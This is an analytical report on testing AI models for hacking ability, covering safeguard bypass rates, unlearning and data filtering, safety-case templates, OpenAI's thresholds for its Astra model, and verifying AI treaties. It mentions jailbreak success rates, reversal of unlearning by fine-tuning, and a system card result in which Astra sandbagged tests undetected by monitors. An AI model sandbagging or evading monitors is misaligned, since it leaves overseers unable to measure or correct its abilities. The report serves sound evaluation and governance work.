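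Safeguards were a weak barrier in tests of two GLM models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports bypassing GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the earlier model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks.

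These scores probably underestimate the worst case. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards intact, and AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss for attack, but neither CAISI nor AISI did the same with GLM-5.2.

Cheap models also allow more attempts. AISI estimated that one long run through its ranges cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could get about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a later test by the company Vals, in which a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the goals in two simulated attacks on companies. A restricted OpenAI model completed 81%, at roughly six to 20 times the cost per attempt.

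A developer may argue that releasing another open-weight model adds little harm because attackers already have one that is nearly as good. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could lead to a dangerous level of ability without any single large step. The argument can also succeed without showing that the model is incapable, because it concerns how much harm the release adds.

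### Leaving knowledge out, or removing it later

Developers could make a claim of inability more durable by ensuring that the model lacks the skill. They could use data filtering, which leaves the relevant material out of the text on which the model first trains, or unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it loses something it knows.

Filtering training data has worked fairly well in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from a model's training data. A word list passed more than 90% of the documents as safe, and a small AI classifier checked the rest, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The filtered models resisted relearning the material when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of similar text. But they could still use the information if somebody supplied it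 in the prompt or through a search tool.

Filtering also seems to work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and passages instead of whole documents. This reduced their largest model's medical ability about as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 7,000. They judged that a developer could train the missing material back in with reasonable efficiency, but that an adversary would find this quite expensive.

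Filtering out only part of the relevant training data may not make a model less capable. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable model without that reduction. A model can also regain at least part of a capability that filtering removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment with Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded certain viral genomes from its training data. Fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities, though nobody knows how good an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been.

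Unlearning takes less computation than training a new model, but its effects are much less durable. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used it to cut one small model's score on a multiple-choice quiz about cyberattacks from 44% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 steps of fine-tuning, a tiny amount of training, could reverse leading unlearning methods. Such unlearning apparently hides knowledge more than it erases it. A tester who quizzed a model straight after unlearning would therefore report an inability that somebody could undo very quickly.

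### Is hacking harder to remove than biology?

Much of the evidence for filtering training data comes from biology and medicine, and there is a good argument that it will not carry over to hacking. A filter can recognise and remove a paper on making a pathogen more dangerous without affecting most users. But an exploit writer mainly needs to understand how programs use memory, how computers on a network identify each other, and how to find out why a program crashed. A model learns these things from ordinary code, manuals and programmers' forums, so a filter that removed all of this material would leave the model unable to program.

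The gpt-oss results fit this argument. The model failed at hacking mostly for reasons that would make it fail at any long computing task, and training it on hacking added little. If general ability limits a model's hacking, a developer who improves its general programming will also improve its hacking, even without intending to.

To get into the network in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, the two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security. Removing descriptions of known attacks would not necessarily have stopped a model that could work out new ones.

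Hacking is also unusually easy to practise. Wei and colleagues note that an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, because success yields a secret file or unauthorised access. A model can therefore try many puzzles and train on its successful solutions, without needing the deleted texts. Restoring a model's skill in biology may require those texts, or a laboratory to check its answers.

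The argument is weaker for attacks that depend on specialised facts. Industrial controllers, phone chips and obscure network protocols have quirks that few documents describe, and a model that had not been trained on those documents would probably take longer to attack these systems. How much longer is uncertain, since a model with internet access could look up whatever is public. Filtering would also remove information that defenders need to protect the same systems.

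One possible compromise is to train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small, removable part of its parameters. The developer could then give approved defenders the full model and everyone else the version without that part. This would work for hacking only if the dangerous knowledge can be separated from ordinary programming knowledge, which is impossible if the argument is right.

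Quiz scores cannot show whether filtering training data removes hacking skill, because a model may be unable to name attacks and still be able to carry them out. A better experiment would train two coding models that differ only in whether material on attacks was filtered out of their training data, and compare how often each builds a working exploit before and after fine-tuning. Until somebody does this with a model that can program well, developers have little basis for claiming that filtering has removed this skill.

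### When to test again

If a developer cannot reliably remove the skill, a claim that the model lacks it should have an expiry date. The date should depend on how far the system was from the dangerous level when it was tested. Suppose it can complete tasks that take an expert *H* hours, the developer is worried about attacks that take *T* hours, and *H* doubles every *D* months. The system will reach the dangerous level after

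D × log₂(T/H) months

For example, suppose testers in January 2027 find that a company's hosted coding assistant can complete two-hour hacking tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens, and the company is worried about 16-hour attacks, which are three doublings away. AISI found that progress over the previous year was about 60% faster when it measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that faster rate, its usual estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time falls to about three months, so the assistant would reach 16 hours in about nine months. Halving that for safety gives an expiry date in the middle of May.

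This trend describes successive new models, so it suits a product that the company keeps upgrading. It is probably too pessimistic for a model that never changes, but that is the safer error. The token budget matters more, because the difference AISI found between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens is worth nearly three doublings. If the testers had used the smaller budget, almost the whole margin might have been gone before they signed the report.

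Some changes cannot wait for the date. The company's published claim might read like this, with invented figures:

- **Claim:** Version 3.1, with the company's standard tools and up to 50 million tokens per run, cannot reliably complete a 16-hour network attack.
- **Evidence:** It failed all 60 runs on a suitable range after the company had fine-tuned it for attack. Its success rate there is at most 4.9%, with 95% confidence.
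- **Expiry:** 15 May 2027.
- **Retest within two weeks if:** the price of a run halves; a new technique raises a similar model's hacking score by ten points; a model that is no better at programming completes the range; or investigators find that somebody has used version 3.1 in a serious attack.
- **Retest before release if:** the company changes the model's parameters or gives it a new tool.
- **If nobody retests in time:** the claim lapses, and the company applies the safeguards it would use for a capable model.

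The last condition cannot work for an open-weight model, because the company no longer controls the copies. Before publishing the parameters, the company would have to allow for later improvements by testing with a much larger budget than attackers now have and requiring the model to fail by a wider margin. Retesting after publication could still show defenders that a model already on thousands of computers has become more dangerous.

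## Deciding whether an AI system's capability can be ruled out

A developer whose model failed 60 simulated attacks still has to explain why those failures show that the model is safe to release. Developers often leave this reasoning unstated. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out the reasoning for hacking step by step, so that critics can point to the exact step they doubt.

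The result is a template for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use safety cases. The template is for an inability argument, meaning that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A developer who cannot show this has to argue that the safeguards would stop the system, or that it would behave well even though it could cause harm.

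### From a broad claim to a test score

The template breaks a claim that is too broad to test into narrower claims, step by step, until evidence can support them. Some steps divide a claim into parts, and others replace a claim about the real world with a claim about a test. The developer has to state the assumption behind each step, for example that the list of parts is complete or that the test resembles the real task.

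Goemans and colleagues follow one branch all the way down. It concerns a "technical non-expert" who wants to attack critical national infrastructure.

1. **Overall risk.** The system is safe to deploy. This also covers dangers such as biological weapons, which need safety cases of their own. Somebody outside the safety case has to decide how much risk is acceptable, given the system's benefits.
2. **Cyber risk.** The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk in a stated setting. An open-weight model needs a more far-sighted argument than a hosted one.
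3. **Known and novel attacks.** Neither attacks that resemble past ones nor entirely new kinds pose an unacceptable risk.
4. **Attacker, method and target.** For known attacks, the developer lists the dangerous combinations and tests at least the easiest. In the example, the system cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
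5. **Proxy tasks and thresholds.** Two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles stand in for the attack, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. The developer has to show that the puzzles predict real success. To set the threshold, it also has to know how non-experts and apprentices score without AI.
6. **Test set-up.** The developer tests the model alone, with some human guidance, or as an assistant to people. It may need several set-ups, because an attacker could build an automated agent that achieves more than the attacker could by chatting with the model.
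7. **Results.** The scores stay below the apprentice threshold, and independent reviewers find no serious errors.
8. **Elicitation.** The testers brought out the model's full ability, so neither poor tools nor sandbagging explains the low scores.

Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the exploitation puzzles using only internet search, and apprentices solve 30%. If non-experts solve 18% with the model's help, their score has nearly doubled, but the claim still holds because they remain well below the apprentices. Under the template, the claim fails only if the model lifts someone into a higher class of attacker.

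It also leaves out the number of attacks. A model that made nobody more skilled could still let one criminal attack a thousand companies instead of ten. Goemans and colleagues left this to later research. They also deferred attacks by AI systems acting on their own, which they called speculative in 2024, but by 2026 models were completing simulated attacks on whole company networks without help.

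### How the argument could fail

The template also includes "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. A developer who lists them shows critics where to look and which problems need fixing.

| Part of the argument | Defeater | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks | Harm may come faster than the developer can notice and respond, especially with open-weight models | Left to the full safety case |
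| Novel attacks | The developer loses money by withdrawing the model, so it may hesitate | Left to the full safety case |
| Choice of attacks | Governments keep some attack methods secret | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| Proxy tasks | The developer may choose tasks that its model does badly | Outside review of the tasks |
| Proxy tasks | Separate scores may miss what skills can achieve together | Outside review, or a common standard for tasks |
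| Elicitation | Attackers may keep their best techniques secret | Set the threshold well below the dangerous level |
| Elicitation | A state may have better training examples than the testers, or fine-tuning may not work | A low threshold helps with better examples |
| Elicitation | A sudden jump in ability may let a scheming model resist fine-tuning | Watch how ability grows across a family of models |

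The conclusion follows only if every claim is true. If the argument depended on eight independent claims and each was 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight were true would be 66%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the developer would have to be 99.4% sure of each claim. Goemans and colleagues treat claims as either true or false, and suggest that later work assign probabilities to them.

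For known attacks, the weakest step is probably the one from infrastructure to puzzles. Setting the threshold requires knowing how well real attackers would do with and without AI, and Goemans and colleagues concede that a lack of reliable data on this makes the whole case less credible. RAND ran a trial to supply such data, but newer models soon made its results outdated.

Elicitation has become less reliable since 2024, when Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that existing models could strategically sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could sandbag without the monitors noticing. OpenAI deliberately set up this behavior, so the result does not show that Astra tends to sandbag.

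Testing the easiest attacks first assumes that a model that fails an easy task will also fail a hard one. That assumption is usually reasonable, but models have uneven skills, as Mythos Preview's early failure on the IT sections of AISI's industrial range showed.

These doubts matter little when a model solves almost none of the puzzles, but a lot when it scores just below the threshold, because a small error anywhere could then mean its true ability is above the threshold. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* advises developers to become less confident in the argument as scores approach the threshold, and to add arguments about safeguards.

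### Attacks that nobody listed

The split between known and novel attacks is complete by definition, since a novel attack is any attack unlike the known ones. Everything the developer failed to think of therefore ends up in the novel branch. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the template asks for evidence of three other things:

- The developer monitors how people use the model and what new attacks appear in the world.
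- It will revise the safety case when it learns of a new danger.
- It can take the model offline quickly in an emergency.

Monitoring and emergency plans are safeguards, and an inability argument is supposed to work without safeguards, so they are not evidence that the model lacks a capability. For novel attacks, the template relies on the developer noticing and reacting in time rather than on the model being unable to carry them out.

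The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December are a good test of this branch. Researchers found them while testing unreleased models, but they are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. Smout reports in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use.

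Neither a list of known attack types, such as exploiting software flaws, phishing and writing malware, nor the tests in the example branch would have covered these weaknesses. Capture-the-flag contests often include cryptography puzzles, but these are designed to be solvable, so a model's score on them is poor evidence of whether it can break a method that cryptographers have trusted for years.

Monitoring would not have helped much. The companies found the weaknesses before release, when the models had no customers to monitor. If an attacker found a similar weakness and used it to read recorded messages, the victims' computers might show no trace of the attack.

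Taking the model offline would be too late once an attacker knew the weakness. The remedy is replacing the algorithms, which is slow. The NCSC wants the most important British services to switch to post-quantum cryptography by 2031 and the rest by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Revising the list of dangers would have worked better. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how researchers used Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, but together they were reason enough to add breaking cryptographic algorithms to any list of dangers. The two companies already test for this before release. Whitehouse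 said that even if the December discovery was unexpected, it was broadly within the scenarios the NCSC had been considering.

A safety case with a fixed list from 2024 would therefore have failed this test, while one revised after July might have passed. Developers have to revise the list as models gain new capabilities, because waiting for an attack before adding it will be too late.

### Treating GPT-5.3-Codex as dangerous

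OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show how a developer responds when it can no longer rely on the inability argument. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for hacking. Both refer to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | It removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
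| What OpenAI has to do | Have safeguards against misuse before release, and against unauthorised actions by the model before large-scale internal use | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified what they must achieve |

The High threshold covers the number of attacks, which the template of Goemans and colleagues leaves out.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past cyberattacks that caused severe harm had all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI tested the first with professional capture-the-flag puzzles, the second with a simulated network, and the third with CVE-Bench, a public set of flaws in web applications.

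All three tests were easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for instance, had no defenders to interrupt the model and less clutter than a real company's network. OpenAI therefore regarded high scores on all three as necessary for High but not sufficient, so it had grounds to rule High out if a model failed any one of them.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

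OpenAI had previously cleared GPT-5.2-Codex, which had not been consistent enough for High, but it scored 87% on CVE-Bench, against 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three runs out of 102 and could easily be chance. The two models did equally well on the professional puzzles. OpenAI also considered the simulated network and other evidence, but the puzzles and CVE-Bench alone would give little reason to clear one model and restrict the other.

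### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. The company began encrypting and isolating the model more strictly, extended monitoring to all work in which Astra acted as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

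OpenAI had already stopped some training for another reason. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run and many other jobs involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August. Monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI restarted a large paused training run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold.

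The evidence came from several kinds of test.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench covered 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's engine for web code. For each flaw, the model received the vulnerable code, a description and the patch. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different V8 flaw and used it to run its own code. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that Astra had seen some of the material in training. It also undermines the score as a measure of reasoning, but a remembered exploit would be just as useful to an attacker.

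Astra built complete exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on the 20 newer V8 flaws in OpenAI's replacement test. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

OpenAI asked Astra to break into a browser and an operating system, both widely used and hardened, through flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work on parts of a task). After 29 hours it broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also took full control of the operating system from an ordinary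 user account within 12 hours.

In outside tests, the security laboratory Irregular saw Astra find and exploit zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no success against fully hardened targets.

The published evidence does not quite match the wording of the threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems, because it covers only one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results suggest that Astra was below Critical, but its tests were not equivalent to OpenAI's because Irregular gave Astra no internet access. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's tests alone, it could have argued for the lower rating, and its own experiments suggest that this would have been wrong. Because one round of testing can miss abilities, OpenAI's framework treats the results of any single round as a lower bound.

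It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the framework's instruction to halt development. The company says it paused work that did not meet its new requirements and continued smaller-scale work that did. It could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then, so the duty to halt no longer applied. But in 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August 2026 it still described changes to the framework as future work. Outsiders cannot tell when the duty began or ended.

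OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with limits on its most advanced security functions. The case for release rested on the claim that refusals, monitoring and restricted access would prevent severe harm, and no longer on the model being unable to cause it.

### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has no comparable threshold for hacking. Its policy covers four threats: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, automated AI research, and misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's assessment of its models, notes that the assessment has no chapter or formal rating for hacking, even though hacking accounts for more of its changes than anything else.

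The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the substantially different version that replaced it in February 2026. The current version, 3.4 (2026), took effect in July and provides for risk reports and outside reviews of them.

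Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels for hacking, weapons and harmful manipulation. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added another type, tracked capability levels. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

A model could therefore cross a formal threshold at OpenAI that has no equivalent at Anthropic. Anthropic still restricts models that are good at hacking, but outsiders cannot check those decisions against a standard it had set in advance. In Anthropic's defence, a threshold is most useful while models are below it. Once every leading model has passed it, the main question is whether the safeguards work.

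### The cost of each mistake

A developer can err by clearing a dangerous model or by restricting a harmless one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first error leads to $500 million in damage on average, the second costs customers and defenders $10 million in lost work, and correct decisions cost nothing.

If the model is 10% likely to be dangerous after all the tests, the expected cost is $50 million for clearing it and $9 million for restricting it, so the developer should restrict it. If the probability is 1%, the expected cost is $5 million for clearing it and $9.9 million for restricting it, so the developer should clear it.

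In general, if *C* is the cost of wrongly clearing a model and *R* the cost of wrongly restricting it, the developer should clear the model only if the probability that it is dangerous is below

R / (C + R)

Here that is 10/510, or about 2%. This rule and the formula for a clean search together give the detection rate a test needs before a clean result justifies clearing the model. The table assumes the test raises no false alarms.

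| Cost of wrongly clearing, compared with wrongly restricting | Detection rate needed if the capability was 10% likely before the test | If it was 50% likely | If it was 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as high | No test needed | 80% | 97.8% |
| 50 times as high | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 500 times as high | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.98% |

Few tests can meet the higher figures, and it is hard to show that any does. To be 95% confident that a test detects at least 98% of capable models, a developer would have to try it on 149 models known to have the capability and miss none. AISI's sandbagging game included only two such models, and the testers missed one of them in each phase.

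A developer can often release a model with monitoring instead of clearing it or withholding it. If monitoring costs $2 million and prevents 80% of the damage, this is the cheapest choice when the probability of danger is between 0.5% and about 7%. OpenAI's tiers of access are a more elaborate version of this approach. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot monitor the copies, so it must either clear the model or withhold it.

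The figure for damage is the hardest to estimate, and most of the damage falls on people who don't make the decision. A developer bears much of the cost of delaying its own product, but an attack may harm hospitals and companies that never bought it. A developer that counts only its own losses will clear models too readily.

### Who has to prove it

In both February and August, OpenAI assumed that the model had the capability unless the evidence ruled it out. There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the claim of absence. The developer has the model, the test results and the money for more tests, and outsiders usually have none of these. If critics had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer would benefit from testing badly, because weak tests are less likely to find evidence of danger.

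The objection is that nobody can completely rule out a capability, so a strict rule would restrict every model, including many harmless ones. Defenders would lose tools they need to fix flaws before attackers find them. The benefits of a release are also easier to overlook than the damage from an attack, because nobody investigates a flaw that a defender fixed in time.

Much of this dispute is about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Someone who thinks that wrongly clearing a model is 50 times as bad as wrongly restricting it will demand 98% confidence that the capability is absent, while someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad will clear any model that is more likely than not to lack it. It would help if developers stated before testing how confident they need to be.

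I think the developer should carry the burden of proof, as long as the standard is a stated level of confidence rather than certainty. That level should be highest for open-weight models, since nobody can correct a mistake after release. If a developer's previous model had the capability, no practical test is likely to rule it out in the next one, and the developer should go straight to arguing about safeguards.

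OpenAI's framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm when attackers can use a similar model elsewhere, but this rule lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

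### Who should judge

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI uses outside testers when it judges that a release warrants them, but these testers report results and do not make the decision.

Two of the defeaters in the template concern this arrangement. A developer may choose tests that its model fails, and it may hesitate to withdraw a profitable product. In 2026, OpenAI twice applied a stricter level before it had proof, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release, which is some evidence against the suspicion. It is harder to know what a company would do if strict treatment meant losing a year's sales.

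Governments are the obvious alternative to developers for making this decision. They know about secret attack methods that a developer's list would miss, and they do not profit from a system's release. GovAI notes that companies' safety frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

But governments have their own interests. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it may want a weakness kept secret for reasons unrelated to public safety. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to have continued. In their statement, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing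 legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also wrote that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

Neither side in that disagreement is neutral. The companies want to keep developing their models, and the agency may want to control what they find. Dividing the work could partly solve this. An independent body could choose the tests and set the threshold before anyone sees the results, and the developer could then run the tests with outside observers. The developer could not pick tests that its model fails, and the government would not need to take possession of the model.

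## Checking another country's AI systems

A government can make a company at home repeat a test in front of outside observers, but it can't make another government do so. One country might promise another that it has no AI model above an agreed level of cyber skill, for example none that can reliably complete a 16-hour attack on a company's network. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a similar rule, under which the training of a large model should stop if its offensive cyber capabilities reach a certain score on an objective benchmark.

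Before the other country can rely on the promise, its inspectors have to answer three questions:

- Has the country declared all its relevant models?
- Is the model they test the one the country uses?
- Can they test it without seeing its parameters or learning new ways to attack?

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest part of the check. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of swapped models and 90% of declared models that are too capable, but only 20% of undeclared models. The government would leave its most capable model undeclared, and the inspectors would have a 20% chance of catching it, however good their tests of declared models were.

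### The six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how rival states could check each other's large AI projects. Large projects are those that use thousands of AI chips (the specialised processors that train and run models) for several months. A country would declare its big clusters of chips and what it ran on them, and inspectors would check that the declarations were accurate and complete.

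The plan has six layers of verification. Each could in principle be sufficient on its own, so a country trying to cheat would have to evade all six.

| Layer | What it observes | What it could detect | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data on each chip | False or missing records of what the chips did | Chip designs secure enough for rivals to trust, and manufacturers that adopt them |
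| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Work that differs from the declaration | Suitable taps, and a way to work out from the data what the chips were doing |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and similar measurements | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof casings, and tests for faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Hidden projects, false declarations and tampering | Little new technology, but staff need a safe way to report |
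| Interviews | What staff tell inspectors | Stories that do not fit together | A reliable way to tell when somebody is lying |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacked computers | Hidden sites and projects | Evidence that other countries can check |

Security features in the chips would give inspectors the fullest view of how the chips are used. A chip with "secure boot" starts only with approved system software, which could record every job and sign a certificate stating which code and data produced each model. But the inspected country controls the chips and may have made them, and researchers working alone on small budgets have broken such features in leading companies' products. If existing chips proved insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

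Network taps avoid relying on the chips' own security, but they produce too much data to store in full. A single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so inspectors would have to take samples. Nobody has yet found a way to prove from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what enters and leaves a cluster. Inspectors would then have raw evidence of how a country used its chips, but they would still have to determine whether that use broke the rules.

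Inspectors would use analogue sensors to estimate how much computing a cluster had done, then re-run random pieces of the declared work on chips they trusted. If the declared work accounted for only 70% of the computing, they would ask about the rest. The estimate is difficult because a chip may run at anything from under 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, and its power use does not translate simply into a number of calculations. A small secret job could go undetected because it fell within the margin of error.

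The layers that rely on people work best against big projects. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With ten people, it would be under 10%. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit an office that the inspectors have secured, and that everyone stay for the same length of time so that nobody stands out.

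### How long it would take

Baker and colleagues recommend building and piloting the equipment, then having the world's best security teams try to break it, and only then manufacturing it in quantity. They do not estimate how many years their plan would take. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives rough estimates of one to five years for a system that re-runs parts of a country's training, and two to five years for secure devices that monitor what each chip is doing. Inspectors could visit data centres and count chips immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that such visits are possible now, but says they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an earlier judgement that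 the most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### Matching the test to the model

British inspectors had trouble showing that Huawei's equipment ran the code they had read. Inspectors who test an AI model have to show that the country's data centres run the same model. They could do this with a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a hash of the model's parameters and of the code that runs it:

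1. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that is meant to stop even the chip's owner from reading or changing what is inside.
2. During the test, the chip computes the fingerprint.
3. The inspectors send a new random number. The chip signs it together with the fingerprint, using a private key stored in the hardware. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old signature.
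4. Later, the inspectors ask the chips in working data centres to do the same, and compare the fingerprints.

Changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, so the method flags harmless updates as well as substituted models. Developers often modify a model between an outside test and its release. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of every change, which would let inspectors limit how much a model could differ from the tested version. But the size of a change does not reliably predict its effect on hacking ability, since a few steps of fine-tuning can restore knowledge that a developer had tried to remove.

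The fingerprint also does not show how people use the model, so an agreement would have to specify the tools and token budget for the test.

Scher and Thiergart estimated that this kind of fingerprinting was one to four years from being ready. They were unsure whether existing chips could withstand a determined state. If a state extracted a chip's private key, it could forge signatures. Without secure chips, inspectors could question the model in use and compare its answers with those from the test. A dishonest government might recognise the questions, or the computers they came from, and have a weaker model answer them.

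Even perfect fingerprints cover only the chips inspectors know about. A country could run the tested model in every declared data centre and a more capable one at an undeclared site.

### Testing the model without taking it

The inspected country needs to keep its model's parameters secret, because inspectors who copied them would give their own government the hacking ability it was trying to limit. The inspectors need to keep the tasks secret until the test begins, because the country could otherwise train its model to fail them.

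A trusted execution environment could protect both sides' secrets. Each side would supply its secrets in encrypted form, and the chip would run only a program that both had approved. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools, but the pilot did not involve hostile governments.

The two countries could also run the test on a small cluster that they secured together. The inspectors would provide and operate the chips, so they could trust the result. The host would control the building, block radio signals and search people for storage devices on the way out.

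In either case, the agreement would limit how much information could leave. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so inspectors could not steal it through a channel that allowed them only one kilobyte. However, a kilobyte may be enough to describe a software flaw that the model found during the test, which the inspectors could then use in an attack.

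The safest output is a single "pass" or "fail", but inspectors could not then read transcripts to find out why a model failed. Baker and colleagues mention human inspectors who would work in isolation, and AI auditors that could read everything and then have their memories wiped. It is unclear when AI auditors will be reliable enough, and both governments would have to trust the same one.

Zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow for confidential tests of this kind. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proving a model's output took about 500,000 times as much computing as producing it. On the chip in their example, proving each token took 803 seconds. Proving the output of a 50-million-token hacking test would take that chip more than 1,200 years.

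Keeping a test confidential is probably easier than making it effective. Scher and Thiergart regard secure testing as mostly a set of narrow technical tasks, but effective testing as a long scientific project. They warn that it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system. Inspectors would at least need permission to fine-tune the model during the test, which would be harder to arrange if the test were run by a program that returns only a verdict.

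### Why counting chips is not enough

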